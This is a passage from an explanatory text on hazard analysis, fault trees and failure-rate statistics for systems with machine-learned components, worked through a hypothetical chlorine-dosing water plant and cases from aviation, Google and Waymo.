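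From 10:50, water with 0.3 milligrams of chlorine per litre enters the mains. Normally the outlet reading would start to fall then, and the AI system would raise the dose. But the hold keeps the reading at 1.0, the target, so the system leaves the dose at 2. The alarm uses the same sensor, so it does not sound until the technician ends the hold at noon. By then nearly 1,200 cubic metres of the under-chlorinated water have gone out to the town, and the tank holds enough of it for another half-hour.

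The sensor, the pump, the alarm and the AI system all worked as designed, and the technician followed the procedure. But the plant's designers had given neither the AI system nor the operator a way to know that the reading was on hold. A cheap repair is to have the sensor send a "held" signal along with its reading, and have an operator test the water by hand until the hold ends.

The FMEA team nearly found this hazard. Its row for a stuck sensor describes the same effect, but the team gave that row a good detection score because the self-test catches stuck sensors, although a sensor on hold passes the test. A HAZOP team looking at the sensor signal might have found the problem under the guide word "late" if a technician had been present. The STPA team, in turn, drew the pump as one box, so it would probably have missed the drain valve and could easily have missed the weakened chlorine solution.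 Waymo, the robotaxi company, has used several methods side by side for similar reasons. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), it chose among fault trees, FMEA and STPA by the type of system and the stage of development, and valued STPA for hazards that come from "non-obvious component interactions".

### Opening the model's box

All three analyses of the plant treated the model as a single component that might give a wrong dose. They did not identify why it would do so or which stage of its development to change. Several research groups have adapted the methods to address both questions.

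*The ML FMEA*, by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the self-driving vehicle developer Torc Robotics, applies FMEA to the making of a model. It divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback after release, and includes a template with typical failures and remedies filled in. In one entry, the failure is a slow data request, which can leave a model trained on the wrong season, and the suggested remedy is to specify season and weather in the request. The remedy in another is to collect rare events deliberately. At the water plant, either entry could have led someone to ask why the records contained no fire. Schmitt and colleagues say that machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies but tend to apply them after a model performs badly. The paper's stated contributions are the method and the template, so it is better evidence that the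 approach is practical than that it prevents accidents.

Qi and colleagues extended HAZOP and tried it on the vision system of an underwater vehicle that has to find its dock. They used ordinary guide words for the vehicle as a whole. For example, "no action" led them to identify that the vehicle could take an erratic path if the camera data stopped. For the process of building the model, they gave old guide words new meanings ("less" now refers to an amount of data) and added others, including "incomplete", "incapable" for data that nobody can label, and "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. They used these to trace poor detection back to causes such as labelling mistakes, which they called latent hazards because a wrong label can't cause harm until the vehicle acts on it.

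Their innermost level covers the stages inside the neural network, and it seems the least useful. One row lists an unsuitable kernel size (the size of the image patch the network processes at once) as a cause of wrong outputs, which is true of almost any image model and has little to do with docking. Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of guide words is quite subjective, and that their way of linking the levels works only if analysts pick the same word for the same problem.

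Chambers also proposes new guide words, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". An example of "misinterpretation" is the factory vehicle mistaking a reflective floor for open space. These words would help a team that knows its factory but not machine learning. However, "overconfidence" names a cause, whereas an older guide word like "less" only describes a deviation, so a team that settles on "overconfidence" could stop looking for other causes. Chambers calls the case study practical evidence for the approach, but labels the worksheets "conceptual" and leaves out hardware faults. The proposal does not represent the regulator's policy.

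The main adaptation of STPA for AI is PHASE, a guideline for people without safety training. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon developed it in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) from three case studies: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin doser that acts without human approval, and text-to-image generators. They drew three control diagrams for each, covering development as well as use, and found that STPA needed only a few changes. They widened the list of losses to include things like privacy and creativity, and sorted unsafe control actions into malfunctions, poor design or misuse, and communication failures.

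Drawing the diagrams raised some useful questions. For example, if a hospital requires doctors to act on the sepsis warning, the warning is a command rather than feedback, and the AI system controls the doctor. A recurring cause across the cases was a missing link between teams, such as when model developers worked with data that another group had collected at another time and had no way to report problems back.

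Rismani and colleagues say that their loss scenarios are not exhaustive. The lead author carried out the analyses, and four people tried an early draft of the guideline, mainly to make its language clearer. Their work shows that STPA can be applied to AI systems, but it is unknown whether it reveals more than a competent team would have found anyway. The same is true of the analyses of the underwater vehicle and the factory vehicle. None of the three studies had a second team analyse the same system with the unmodified method.

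### Does it pay?

Some of the most concrete evidence comes from Google, which uses STPA to prevent software outages. In a 2021 pilot, two engineers spent five months working part-time on an analysis. The pilot's report, by Falzone and Thomas, concluded that doing the same work at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025). Preventing even one major outage at Google would have covered the cost of the engineers' time.

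The number is a judgement made with hindsight, though. A cause is easier to spot in a diagram after the incident, and spotting it early would not guarantee that someone fixed it. Thomas is also not a neutral judge, as *Quality Control for RealWorld STPA* (Thomas, 2026) lists "Co-Developer of System-Theoretic Process Analysis" as an area of Thomas's expertise.

Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 Google outage that closely resembles the held chlorine reading. A program called the rightsizer reduced the computing quota of any service that seemed to use less than its share. It received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low and, as designed, calculated a smaller quota. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that a person could step in, but no one had arranged for a person to be told about the pending cut. The delay therefore created no human decision point,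 and the cut caused a significant outage. Because Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe the outage in hindsight, it illustrates STPA more than it tests it. They also report finding hundreds of hazardous scenarios in other Google systems before any outage, with each analysis taking some engineer-weeks.

Klein, Holthaus and Barroso (2025), in *STPA for Software Systems*, describe one of the systems Google analysed, which puts road closures on Google Maps. It receives regular lists of closures from another company, compares each list with the previous one, and sends Maps only the differences. If a request to close 25th Street gets lost, the street is still on the next list, so the system finds no difference and never tries again. Drivers see the street as open for as long as the closure lasts. The system should have compared each list with the map instead. Klein and colleagues say that the analysis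 took 26 engineer-hours, which is probably accurate, and that fixing the flaw later would have taken months, which is a rough estimate of work that was never done.

Engineers need some training before they can use STPA. *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes how, after a course on control structures, Google decided to teach all the steps of STPA in a set of one-hour courses. These were meant to help engineers make a strong start on their own systems before an STPA expert joined them.

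Leveson and Thomas make the boldest claim in their handbook. They write that in many comparisons, STPA always found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. In some cases the analysts did not know that the system had already had an accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. That is a good test design, but the handbook supports the claim only by citing presentations at the developers' own workshops. Even the evaluation sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration has Thomas as its first author (Thomas and Van Houdt (2024), in *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*), although specialists from American, European and Brazilian regulators took part (vanHoudt and Thomas (2025), in *Regulator Evaluations of STPA in Aviation*).

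A convincing comparison would give equally skilled teams the same system and the same number of hours, and have people with no stake in the result count what each team found and weigh its importance. Fifty trivial scenarios matter less than one serious one, such as a held sensor. Until more such studies exist, it is reasonable to believe that STPA finds design flaws that working through a list of parts would miss, and to be sceptical that it finds everything else as well.

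### Language models as analysts

Much of this work consists of filling in tables, which language models do quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse a simple app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups with an interest in the app, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge them into 50, with people deciding how finely to divide them. The researchers say they would not otherwise have anticipated some of the hazards, such as recommendations for trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions.

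A long list still needs sorting, and some entries do not belong on it. One of the 50, "System lacks a centralized dashboard", describes a missing solution rather than a state that leads to a loss. Hong and colleagues analysed three hazards further: poor personalisation, the missing dashboard and the lack of a way to withdraw consent. They did not include the dangerous trails. They meant the example as an illustration and may have chosen for convenience, but a real team with 50 entries to sort in one afternoon could make the same choice. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably write a better list. As Hong and colleagues acknowledge, somebody would still have to decide which entries matter.

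The errors are harder to deal with than the volume. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI-assisted STPA tools cite safety standards that don't apply or don't exist, and write constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe". Many tools also don't record which prompt and model produced each result. An invented standard is especially harmful because a reviewer may assume that someone has already checked the point.

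Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool and derived 29 rules for it. On 20 test prompts designed to provoke errors, 21 of these rules raised the tool's average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. They also tried to use disagreement between models as a warning sign. At first the tool reported total disagreement whenever two models had given the same controller different names. An improved version compared shared words, but for most kinds of entry it still found 43 to 61 percentage points less agreement than a comparison by meaning. Simple counts of how many hazards each model found are therefore of little use.

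Someone reviewing a hazard list drafted by a model is in the same position as a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion first. The reviewer can check the listed hazards for errors, but nothing in the list points to the ones the model missed. A sensible precaution is for the team to write its own list before opening the model's, then look closely at any hazard that appears on only one.

### The list is never finished

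No method lets analysts show that they have found every way a loss can happen, although Klein and colleagues describe the output of STPA as a "comprehensive list of all the ways a system can have a loss". A HAZOP covers only the flows and guide words that the team chose, and an FMEA covers only the failures that somebody wrote down.

STPA has the best claim to completeness because its four kinds of unsafe control action cover every way a command can go wrong, but they cover only the commands in the diagram. If the plant's analysts had left out the technician's "hold" button, even careful work in the later steps would probably not have recovered it. Analysts must also specify the context in which each kind of action is unsafe, such as "when dissolved peat is using up chlorine", and no complete list of contexts exists. Tetteh and colleagues built a tool that creates a slot for each kind of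 error in each command and makes the language model fill it, which they call "completeness by construction". But the model first writes the list of controllers and commands freely, so the analysis is complete only for what is on that list.

A team can estimate how many hazards it has missed with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose two teams analyse the plant separately. One finds 40 hazardous scenarios and the other finds 30, with 20 in common. The second team therefore found half of the first team's scenarios. If its 30 are also half of all the scenarios that exist, the total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about 10 are missing. This estimate assumes that all scenarios are equally easy to find and that the teams think independently. Neither assumption is true. Scenarios that are hard for one team to find tend to be hard for the other, so the real number missing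 is probably higher than 10. Two copies of the same language model would find nearly the same scenarios, so the estimate would be close to zero even if many were missing.

A more practical approach is to rely less on the list of causes. The plant has only three hazards, and its engineers can guard against each one directly. An outlet valve that closes whenever the chlorine is low protects the town whether the cause is peat, ash, weak solution, a mix-up of units or something nobody has thought of. The valve fails if it takes its reading from the sensor that the technician has put on hold, so it needs a second outlet sensor, which the technician should service on a different day.

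## How does a fault tree trace a harm back to a model's error?

The hazard analyses gave the water plant's engineers a list of things that can go wrong. The engineers can use a fault tree to find out which of these are enough to send badly disinfected water into the mains, and how often that would happen. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works back to the combinations of causes that would produce it.

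Bell Telephone Laboratories conceived fault tree analysis in 1962, and its first successful use was on the Minuteman nuclear missile, according to Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*. A 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used the method to estimate the odds of a reactor meltdown. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC, says the agency disavowed the study's executive summary for hiding the uncertainty in its numbers, then returned to the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

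### Gates and cut sets

Suppose the engineers install the automatic outlet valve but save money by connecting it to the outlet sensor the AI system already uses. The event they want to prevent, which analysts call the top event, is water with too little chlorine entering the mains.

- Water with too little chlorine enters the mains (AND)
  - The dose is too low (OR)
    - The model misjudges the water
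    - The outlet sensor reads too high
  - The outlet valve stays open (OR)
    - The valve jams
    - The outlet sensor reads too high

An AND gate joins events that must all happen, while an OR gate joins events of which any one is enough. Basic events are those at the ends of the branches, which the team does not break down further. This tree has three, because the sensor appears twice. If the sensor reads too high, the AI system lowers a correct dose, and the valve gets no signal to close.

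A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would make it insufficient. The plant's two minimal cut sets are the sensor error alone and the model's misjudgement together with a jammed valve. A minimal cut set with only one event is a single point of failure, and analysts look for those before they calculate anything.

To calculate, they need two rules, which Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, sets out along with their shortcuts:

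P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If A and B are independent, P(B, given A) equals P(B), so an AND gate multiplies the two probabilities. For rare events, the last term of the OR rule is tiny, and leaving it out slightly overestimates the probability, which is safer than underestimating it.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance on any given day that the model misjudges the water, a 1 in 2,000 chance that the sensor reads too high, and a 1 in 100 chance that the valve would jam. The table compares this plant with one that has a second, independent sensor for the valve, using daily chances in 100,000.

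| Minimal cut set | One shared sensor | Two sensors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The shared sensor reads too high | 50 | – |
| The model misjudges the water and the valve jams | 1 | 1 |
| The AI system's sensor reads too high and the valve jams | – | 0.5 |
| The model misjudges the water and the valve's sensor reads too high | – | 0.05 |
| Both sensors read too high | – | 0.025 |
| Total | 51 | 1.6 |

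The top event happens about once in five years with the shared sensor and once in 174 years with two separate sensors. An analyst who calculated the first tree gate by gate would miss this difference. The dose is too low with probability 0.0015, and the valve stays open with probability 0.0105. Multiplying these treats the shared sensor as if it were two, so the result, 1.6 in 100,000, is correct for the plant with two sensors, not the one with a shared sensor.

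The table also shows that the model's errors contribute about 2% of the risk when the sensor is shared, so retraining the model would hardly help the town. With two sensors, they contribute two-thirds, and retraining becomes one of the best ways for the plant to reduce the risk.

A few cut sets often account for most of the total probability. Jahanian's example, an industrial shutdown system with three sensors and two valves, has seven minimal cut sets, and the failure of both valves accounts for 95% of the total.

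Like a HAZOP or an FMEA, a fault tree may be incomplete, and it covers only the causes of its one top event. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns against building a tree by pasting FMEA tables together, because an FMEA doesn't record how failures combine.

### Working forward instead

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts from one cause and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works.

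Out of 1,000 days on which the model at the two-sensor plant sets too low a dose, the valve stays open on about 10, and underdosed water reaches the town. On the other 990, the valve closes and the town uses stored water. If, on one in 20 of those days, the stored water runs out before the operators can correct the dose, the taps run dry on about 50 days. The remaining 940 days end without a loss.

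The fault tree for weak water does not show the dry taps, because they belong to a different top event. This event tree leaves out every case that starts with a sensor. Analysts therefore often use both, and use a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard is to fail at its branch of the event tree.

### Twelve images of a sign

The plant's engineers calculated the risk from failure probabilities. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, instead starts with an acceptable risk and works out how accurate a model has to be.

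The example is a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a no-entry sign. A camera on the aircraft films the scene ahead, and a neural network checks each image for a sign. The pilots rely mainly on their own eyes, and the warning is a backup in case they are distracted. The analysis therefore rates a failure of the warning as "minor", a severity for which aviation guidance accepts one failure in 1,000 flight hours.

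Pai takes most of the fault tree's probability budgets from an earlier study of the same system by Dmitriev and colleagues. The budget for signs missed by the image-recognition component is 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves this to a target of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. Pai also corrects the earlier tree, which treated a missing alert as if the warning system were not working. An alert can be missing while all the equipment works, because the network didn't recognise the sign.

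The system has to work from 85 metres away. At 30 knots, an aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes, which leaves about 19 metres for detection. The aircraft crosses that distance in 1.2 seconds, which gives the system twelve images in which to find each sign. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the twelve images, so it misses the sign if the network fails in seven or more.

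Suppose the network misses the sign in 10% of images, and each miss is independent of the others. The binomial formula gives the probability of exactly seven misses:

792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.000047

Here 792 is the number of ways to choose seven images out of twelve, 0.1⁷ is the probability that the network misses the sign in all seven, and 0.9⁵ is the probability that it finds the sign in the other five. Adding the probabilities of eight to twelve misses, calculated the same way, brings the total to 0.00005. The network misses the sign in one image out of ten, but with voting the system misses only one sign in 20,000, which is a quarter of the target rate.

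The highest miss rate per image that still meets the target is about 12.4%, which brings the total to 2 in 10,000. Pai requires a rate of at most 10% to leave a margin.

A test measures the miss rate only approximately, so the engineers also need enough images to be confident that a network measured at 10% isn't really above 12.4%. The gap is 2.4 percentage points. Pai allows the measurement to be off by half of that, 1.2 points, and accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality then gives the number of images:

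ln(2 ÷ 0.001) ÷ (2 × 0.012²) = 26,393, rounded up

Halving the tolerance would quadruple the number of images needed. The number is also pessimistic, as Pai points out, because the inequality holds for any distribution of errors. A normal approximation would give roughly 7,000 images for a miss rate near 10%. Both calculations require independent images, so twelve images of the same sign don't count as twelve separate samples.

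The calculation ignores false alarms, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements more lenient than they should be. If only misses mattered, engineers could confirm a sign after a single detection. The chance of missing it would then be 0.1¹², or one in a trillion, but any false detection would trigger the warning, and pilots would soon ignore the warnings.

### When all twelve fail together

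Multiplying twelve probabilities gives a failure rate of one in a trillion, which isn't believable for a camera and a neural network. The multiplication is valid only if the images are independent, but they show the same sign in the same light within 1.2 seconds.

Suppose low sun hides the sign in all twelve images in one of every 1,000 encounters. The system then misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target, however well the network performs in other encounters. If the network's miss rate is 10% in those other encounters, the system can meet the target only if such glare occurs in fewer than about one in 6,700 encounters.

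The shared cause doesn't have to blind the camera completely. In the last row of this table, heavy rain affects one encounter in 100 and raises the miss rate from 9.5% to 50%.

| Conditions | Average miss rate per image | Signs missed per 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent misses | 10% | 5 |
| The same, plus total glare once in 1,000 encounters | 10.1% | 105 |
| Heavy rain once in 100 encounters | 9.9% | About 390 |
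| Target | – | 20 |

A test that counts misses per image could not distinguish these three cases. The rain case has the lowest miss rate per image, although it misses signs almost 80 times as often as the first case.

Glare is an example of a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several components or safeguards that the analysis assumed were independent. NASA's handbook gives the example of three backup components that each fail one time in 1,000. All three fail together one time in a billion if their failures are independent, but one time in 100,000, or 10,000 times as often, if 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three. Engineers call that 1% the beta factor, and the handbook recommends adding the common-cause failure to the tree as a separate event wherever a design relies on identical active parts.

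The water plant's fault tree would also need such an event for its two sensors, especially if they are the same make and one technician calibrates both. If one error in ten affects both sensors, weak water reaches the town about once every 42 years instead of once every 174.

Pai acknowledges that the twelve images are correlated and that the example therefore doesn't meet the formula's independence condition. Pai argues that the formula is used only to set the requirements, and that engineers must then verify the system on realistic, correlated sequences of images without using the formula. According to Pai, the requirements meet the safety target "by construction", because they follow mathematically from it.

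This defence works for the requirement on the whole component, which is to miss fewer than 2 signs in 10,000. If engineers test the component directly against that limit on realistic encounters, it doesn't matter how they derived the limit. The defence is much weaker for the requirement on the network, because the network in the rain example misses fewer than 10% of images but still misses signs at almost 20 times the target rate. A supplier who reports only a miss rate per image has not shown that the warning system is safe enough.

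An analyst can improve the tree by giving glare its own basic event. "The system misses the sign" would become an OR gate with two inputs, "glare hides the sign in every image" and "the network misses seven or more images for separate reasons." This fits NASA's advice to break events down only as far as the data and the purpose of the analysis justify, but far enough to reveal dependencies. An analyst could split a valve into more than a hundred parts, for example, but no data exist for most of them. For a neural network, the advice is a reason to list the conditions that make many of its outputs wrong at once, rather than its layers.

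### Should software have a failure probability?

Pai's tree includes a failure probability for software, which aviation practice would normally leave out. Engineers assign such probabilities to hardware, but the main guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid them.

The reason is that software doesn't wear out. A program that gives the wrong answer to some input will give the same wrong answer every time, and the error has been there since somebody wrote it. Developers are supposed to find and remove such errors. The guidelines therefore prescribe how rigorously they must work, with more demanding reviews and tests for software whose failure would do more harm. The result is a level of confidence in the program, not a rate of failure. Pai follows this convention for the ordinary software in the warning system, leaving its logic errors out of the tree. (The convention isn't universal.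 NASA's handbook lists software errors among the faults that a tree can include.)

A trained network, like a program, will make the same mistake every time it is given the same image. Pai argues that the randomness comes from the world, which determines the images that reach the camera. The probability that the network will be wrong about the next image is the sum of the probabilities of meeting each image it gets wrong. Machine-learning researchers already estimate this quantity and call it the generalisation error.

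One objection is that the same argument would give a failure probability to all software, since ordinary programs also receive unpredictable inputs. That seems logically right, but in practice developers can usually fix the bugs they find in an ordinary program, and the remaining bugs may show up too rarely to matter. A network still makes errors after its developers have finished, and in Pai's example the requirements allow them in one image out of ten. Leaving these errors out of the tree would mean assuming that the network never misses a sign.

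A more serious objection is that the probability depends on both the network and its surroundings. A network that misses 10% of signs at sunny airports may miss 40% in snow. A pump's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, but engineers have long experience of how heat or vibration affects pumps. Pai accepts that the probability is constant only while the mix of images stays the same, and therefore relies on a carefully described operating domain.

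There is also a risk that a number will replace the rigour. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components, and some regulatory publications have already proposed linking safety targets to model performance. This seems the best way to settle the dispute, provided that the number comes with the conditions in which somebody measured it. (How well anyone can measure it is a separate problem.)

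### Networks instead of trees

In the example, glare can be a separate event because it either hides the sign completely or has no effect. Rain is harder to fit into a fault tree because it only makes each miss more likely. Bayesian networks can represent causes like this.

A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run between related quantities. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that point to it. For the no-entry sign, an arrow would run from "rain" to each of the twelve images, and each image would have a 50% chance of a miss in rain and 9.5% otherwise. The misses are then independent only once the weather is known, which is much closer to the truth. The network can also be used to infer a cause from its effect. In the glare example, if the system has just missed a sign, the probability that glare hid it is 100 in 105,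 or about 95%.

*Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) compares a fault tree with a Bayesian network for a car's perception system, using made-up numbers meant to be realistic. The car has two sensors and overlooks an object almost only when both sensors miss it. In the fault tree, heavy traffic affects one sensor and a blocked view independently affects the other. The Bayesian network adds that heavy traffic makes a blocked view more likely, so heavy traffic can weaken both sensors at once.

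This dependence mattered little. Heavy traffic made the car overlook objects 9.6 times as often as light traffic did, but only about 2% of the increase came through blocked views alone, and 82% came through the other sensor alone. The fault tree instead went wrong by implying that the car would never overlook anything if traffic were never heavy, because its gates allowed no other route to failure. In the Bayesian network, avoiding heavy traffic cut failures by a factor of 3.6.

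Gansch and colleagues draw the arrows from cause to effect, which makes the network useful for choosing a fix. In another of their examples, a camera detects objects better in bright images. The images are bright mostly because the sun is out, and the good weather, rather than the brightness, improves detection. Using software to brighten every image raises the share of overlooked objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, whereas aiming for medium brightness lowers it to 5.39%. The differences are small, but an engineer who brightened the images because of the correlation would have made the system worse.

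The drawback is that someone has to fill in the probability tables. An OR gate with three inputs needs only three probabilities, but a node with three causes, each of which can be low, medium or high, needs a table with 27 rows. Gansch and colleagues recommend having experts draw the arrows and estimating the probabilities from data, but they have not yet tried this with data from a real system.

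Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network doesn't by itself add knowledge. Dai and Kantarci (2025), in *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, built a fault tree for driverless car collisions, converted it gate by gate, and got the same collision probability from the tree and the network. As they say, this is a check on the conversion, but it also means that the network kept the tree's assumption that basic events are independent.

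A bigger problem is that they assigned failure rates to the basic events at random, subject to a total of 100 failures per billion hours. They then report that perception is the largest contributor, with 46 of the 100. In their tree, 18 basic events can each cause a collision alone, and 8 of these, or 44%, concern perception. The result therefore mostly reflects how many perception events they included, and is almost no evidence of which parts of a driverless car are dangerous.

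### From what could happen to what did

Engineers also use fault trees after an accident, when they know which basic events occurred and want to know which of them caused it. The usual test is whether the accident would still have happened without a given event. This test often fails in systems with backups. If two faults occurred on the same day and each was enough to make the chlorine dose too low, removing just one would not have prevented the low dose, so the test finds that neither was a cause.

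Philosophers and computer scientists study this problem as actual causality. The most widely used theory in computer science, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, lets the investigator change or hold fixed other parts of the system while testing whether an event is a cause. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) works out which events in a fault tree are causes under three versions of the theory.

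Suppose the two-sensor plant sends weak water to the town on a day when the model misjudges ash in the river, the AI system's sensor reads too high, and the outlet valve jams. The valve's own sensor works. Two minimal cut sets have therefore occurred: the model's error with the jammed valve, and the sensor error with the jammed valve.

Under both the original and updated versions of the theory, every event in these cut sets is a cause, so the model's error, the sensor error and the jammed valve each count separately. Under the modified version, which Halpern proposed later as a simplification, a cause is a smallest set of events whose absence would have prevented the outcome. The jammed valve alone is one such set, and the model's error and the sensor error together are the other. This version is more useful for deciding what to repair, because it shows that a working valve would have protected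 the town that day, while a better model would have helped only if the sensor had also been right.

The choice of version can also affect who gets the blame. Caltais and colleagues use the example of a "fish doorbell" in Utrecht, where members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring a bell when they see fish waiting at a lock. The lock stays shut if the electricity fails, or if both the public and the lock operator fail to act. If the power is out and nobody rings, but the operator is paying attention, only the power failure is a cause in the obvious tree. But an analyst can redraw the tree with different gates and the same minimal cut sets so that the public's silence is also a cause under the original version of the theory.

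Caltais and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the gates in the middle of a tree stand for real events that might have causes of their own. For an investigation that could lead to somebody losing a job, it seems more like a reason to use the modified version, which depends only on the tree's logic and not on how the analyst drew it. The modified version is also easier to apply, because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed set of basic events is a cause. For the other two versions, the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. Caltais and colleagues leave it to future work to test how well their algorithms run on large trees.

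Investigators using any of the three versions need to know which basic events occurred. A jammed valve is easy to confirm afterwards. To show that the model misjudged the water, they need a record of the sensor readings it received and the dose it chose, and an independent measurement of how much chlorine the water needed. Even then, the tree only identifies the model's error as a cause, and finding out that the training records contained no wildfire takes a different kind of investigation.

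## How well can a model's failure rate be known?

The fault tree for the water plant assumed a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model misjudges the water on any given day. The plant's engineers could try to measure the actual rate by running the model and counting its failures, but a good model rarely fails, and after a year they might have none to count.

### The rule of three

A run without failures is still evidence. Suppose the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians often draw the line at 5%, and look for the p at which a clean run would be exactly that unlikely:

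(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n independent trials without a failure, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n. By the same rule, a reviewer who catches all 30 planted errors probably misses fewer than one error in ten.

The plant needs 3,000 days without a misjudgement, more than eight years, to support an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 per day. Three years without one would support a bound of only 1 in 365. The true rate could be far below either bound, since a model that never failed would produce the same record.

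Engineers often set targets per demand, meaning per occasion on which a system has to act. For a target of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 demands without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails. On a test rig that creates a demand every minute, 30,000 demands take three weeks. If the engineers wait for real emergencies, and one comes each month, they need 2,500 years. (Pai's 26,393 images were enough for the no-entry signs because the requirements allowed the network to miss one image in ten.)

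### One failure in a billion hours

The most often quoted target of this kind comes from civil aviation, which requires fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a manufacturer would need 3 billion hours without a failure to demonstrate this rate, which would take 1,000 aircraft flying day and night 342 years.

The target is not excessive. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that it leaves about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They note that the target officially excludes software faults, so no one has to show that the software meets it. They thought software should not be exempt, but concluded that no available method could show complex software to be this reliable.

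Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar conclusion in the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. On average, it would take 1.1 million years of testing to see the first failure on one machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Fixing each bug as it appears lowers a program's failure rate, and a "reliability growth model" extrapolates the trend to estimate how many fixes the program needs to meet a target rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

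Littlewood and Strigini explain why fixing bugs improves reliability more slowly as testing goes on. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, so the remaining ones cause failures less often, and removing each of them helps less. In tests of one command-and-control system, total test time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

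They also calculate that, for an observer with no other knowledge, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has a t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failure. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. An observer who wants to be 95% sure can predict only the next 53 hours.

Slow systems are a partial exception, because testers can run their inputs faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's wait for a first failure drops to 16 months for a system that gets one input a day, but it is still 1,900 years for one that gets an input every minute, like the plant's model. Testers also need the right answer to every input, and finding it may take much longer than running the test.

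These limits come from the arithmetic of rare events, so they apply to neural networks as much as they did to software in 1993. They matter less when the tolerable failure rate is higher, as it often is outside aviation.

### 275 million miles

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, two researchers at the policy institute RAND, applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. They calculated that showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

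A developer would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that self-driving cars with a death rate 20% below that of human drivers are safer. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' rate of reported injuries is no higher than the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

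Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some of the comparisons that Kalra and Paddock thought impractical in 2016 are now possible. This doesn't refute their argument, because most of those miles come from a service already open to the public.

The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided on Waymo's safety page. Waymo plots its confidence intervals as error bars. The intervals here come from an exact Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as known.

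| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag deploying in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that federal regulators require regardless of fault. The human rates come from police-reported crashes in the same areas, excluding freeways, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. This correction is uncertain, but the reduction would still be about 74% without it. The other two rows have no correction, so their human rates are probably too low.

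### Criticism from outside

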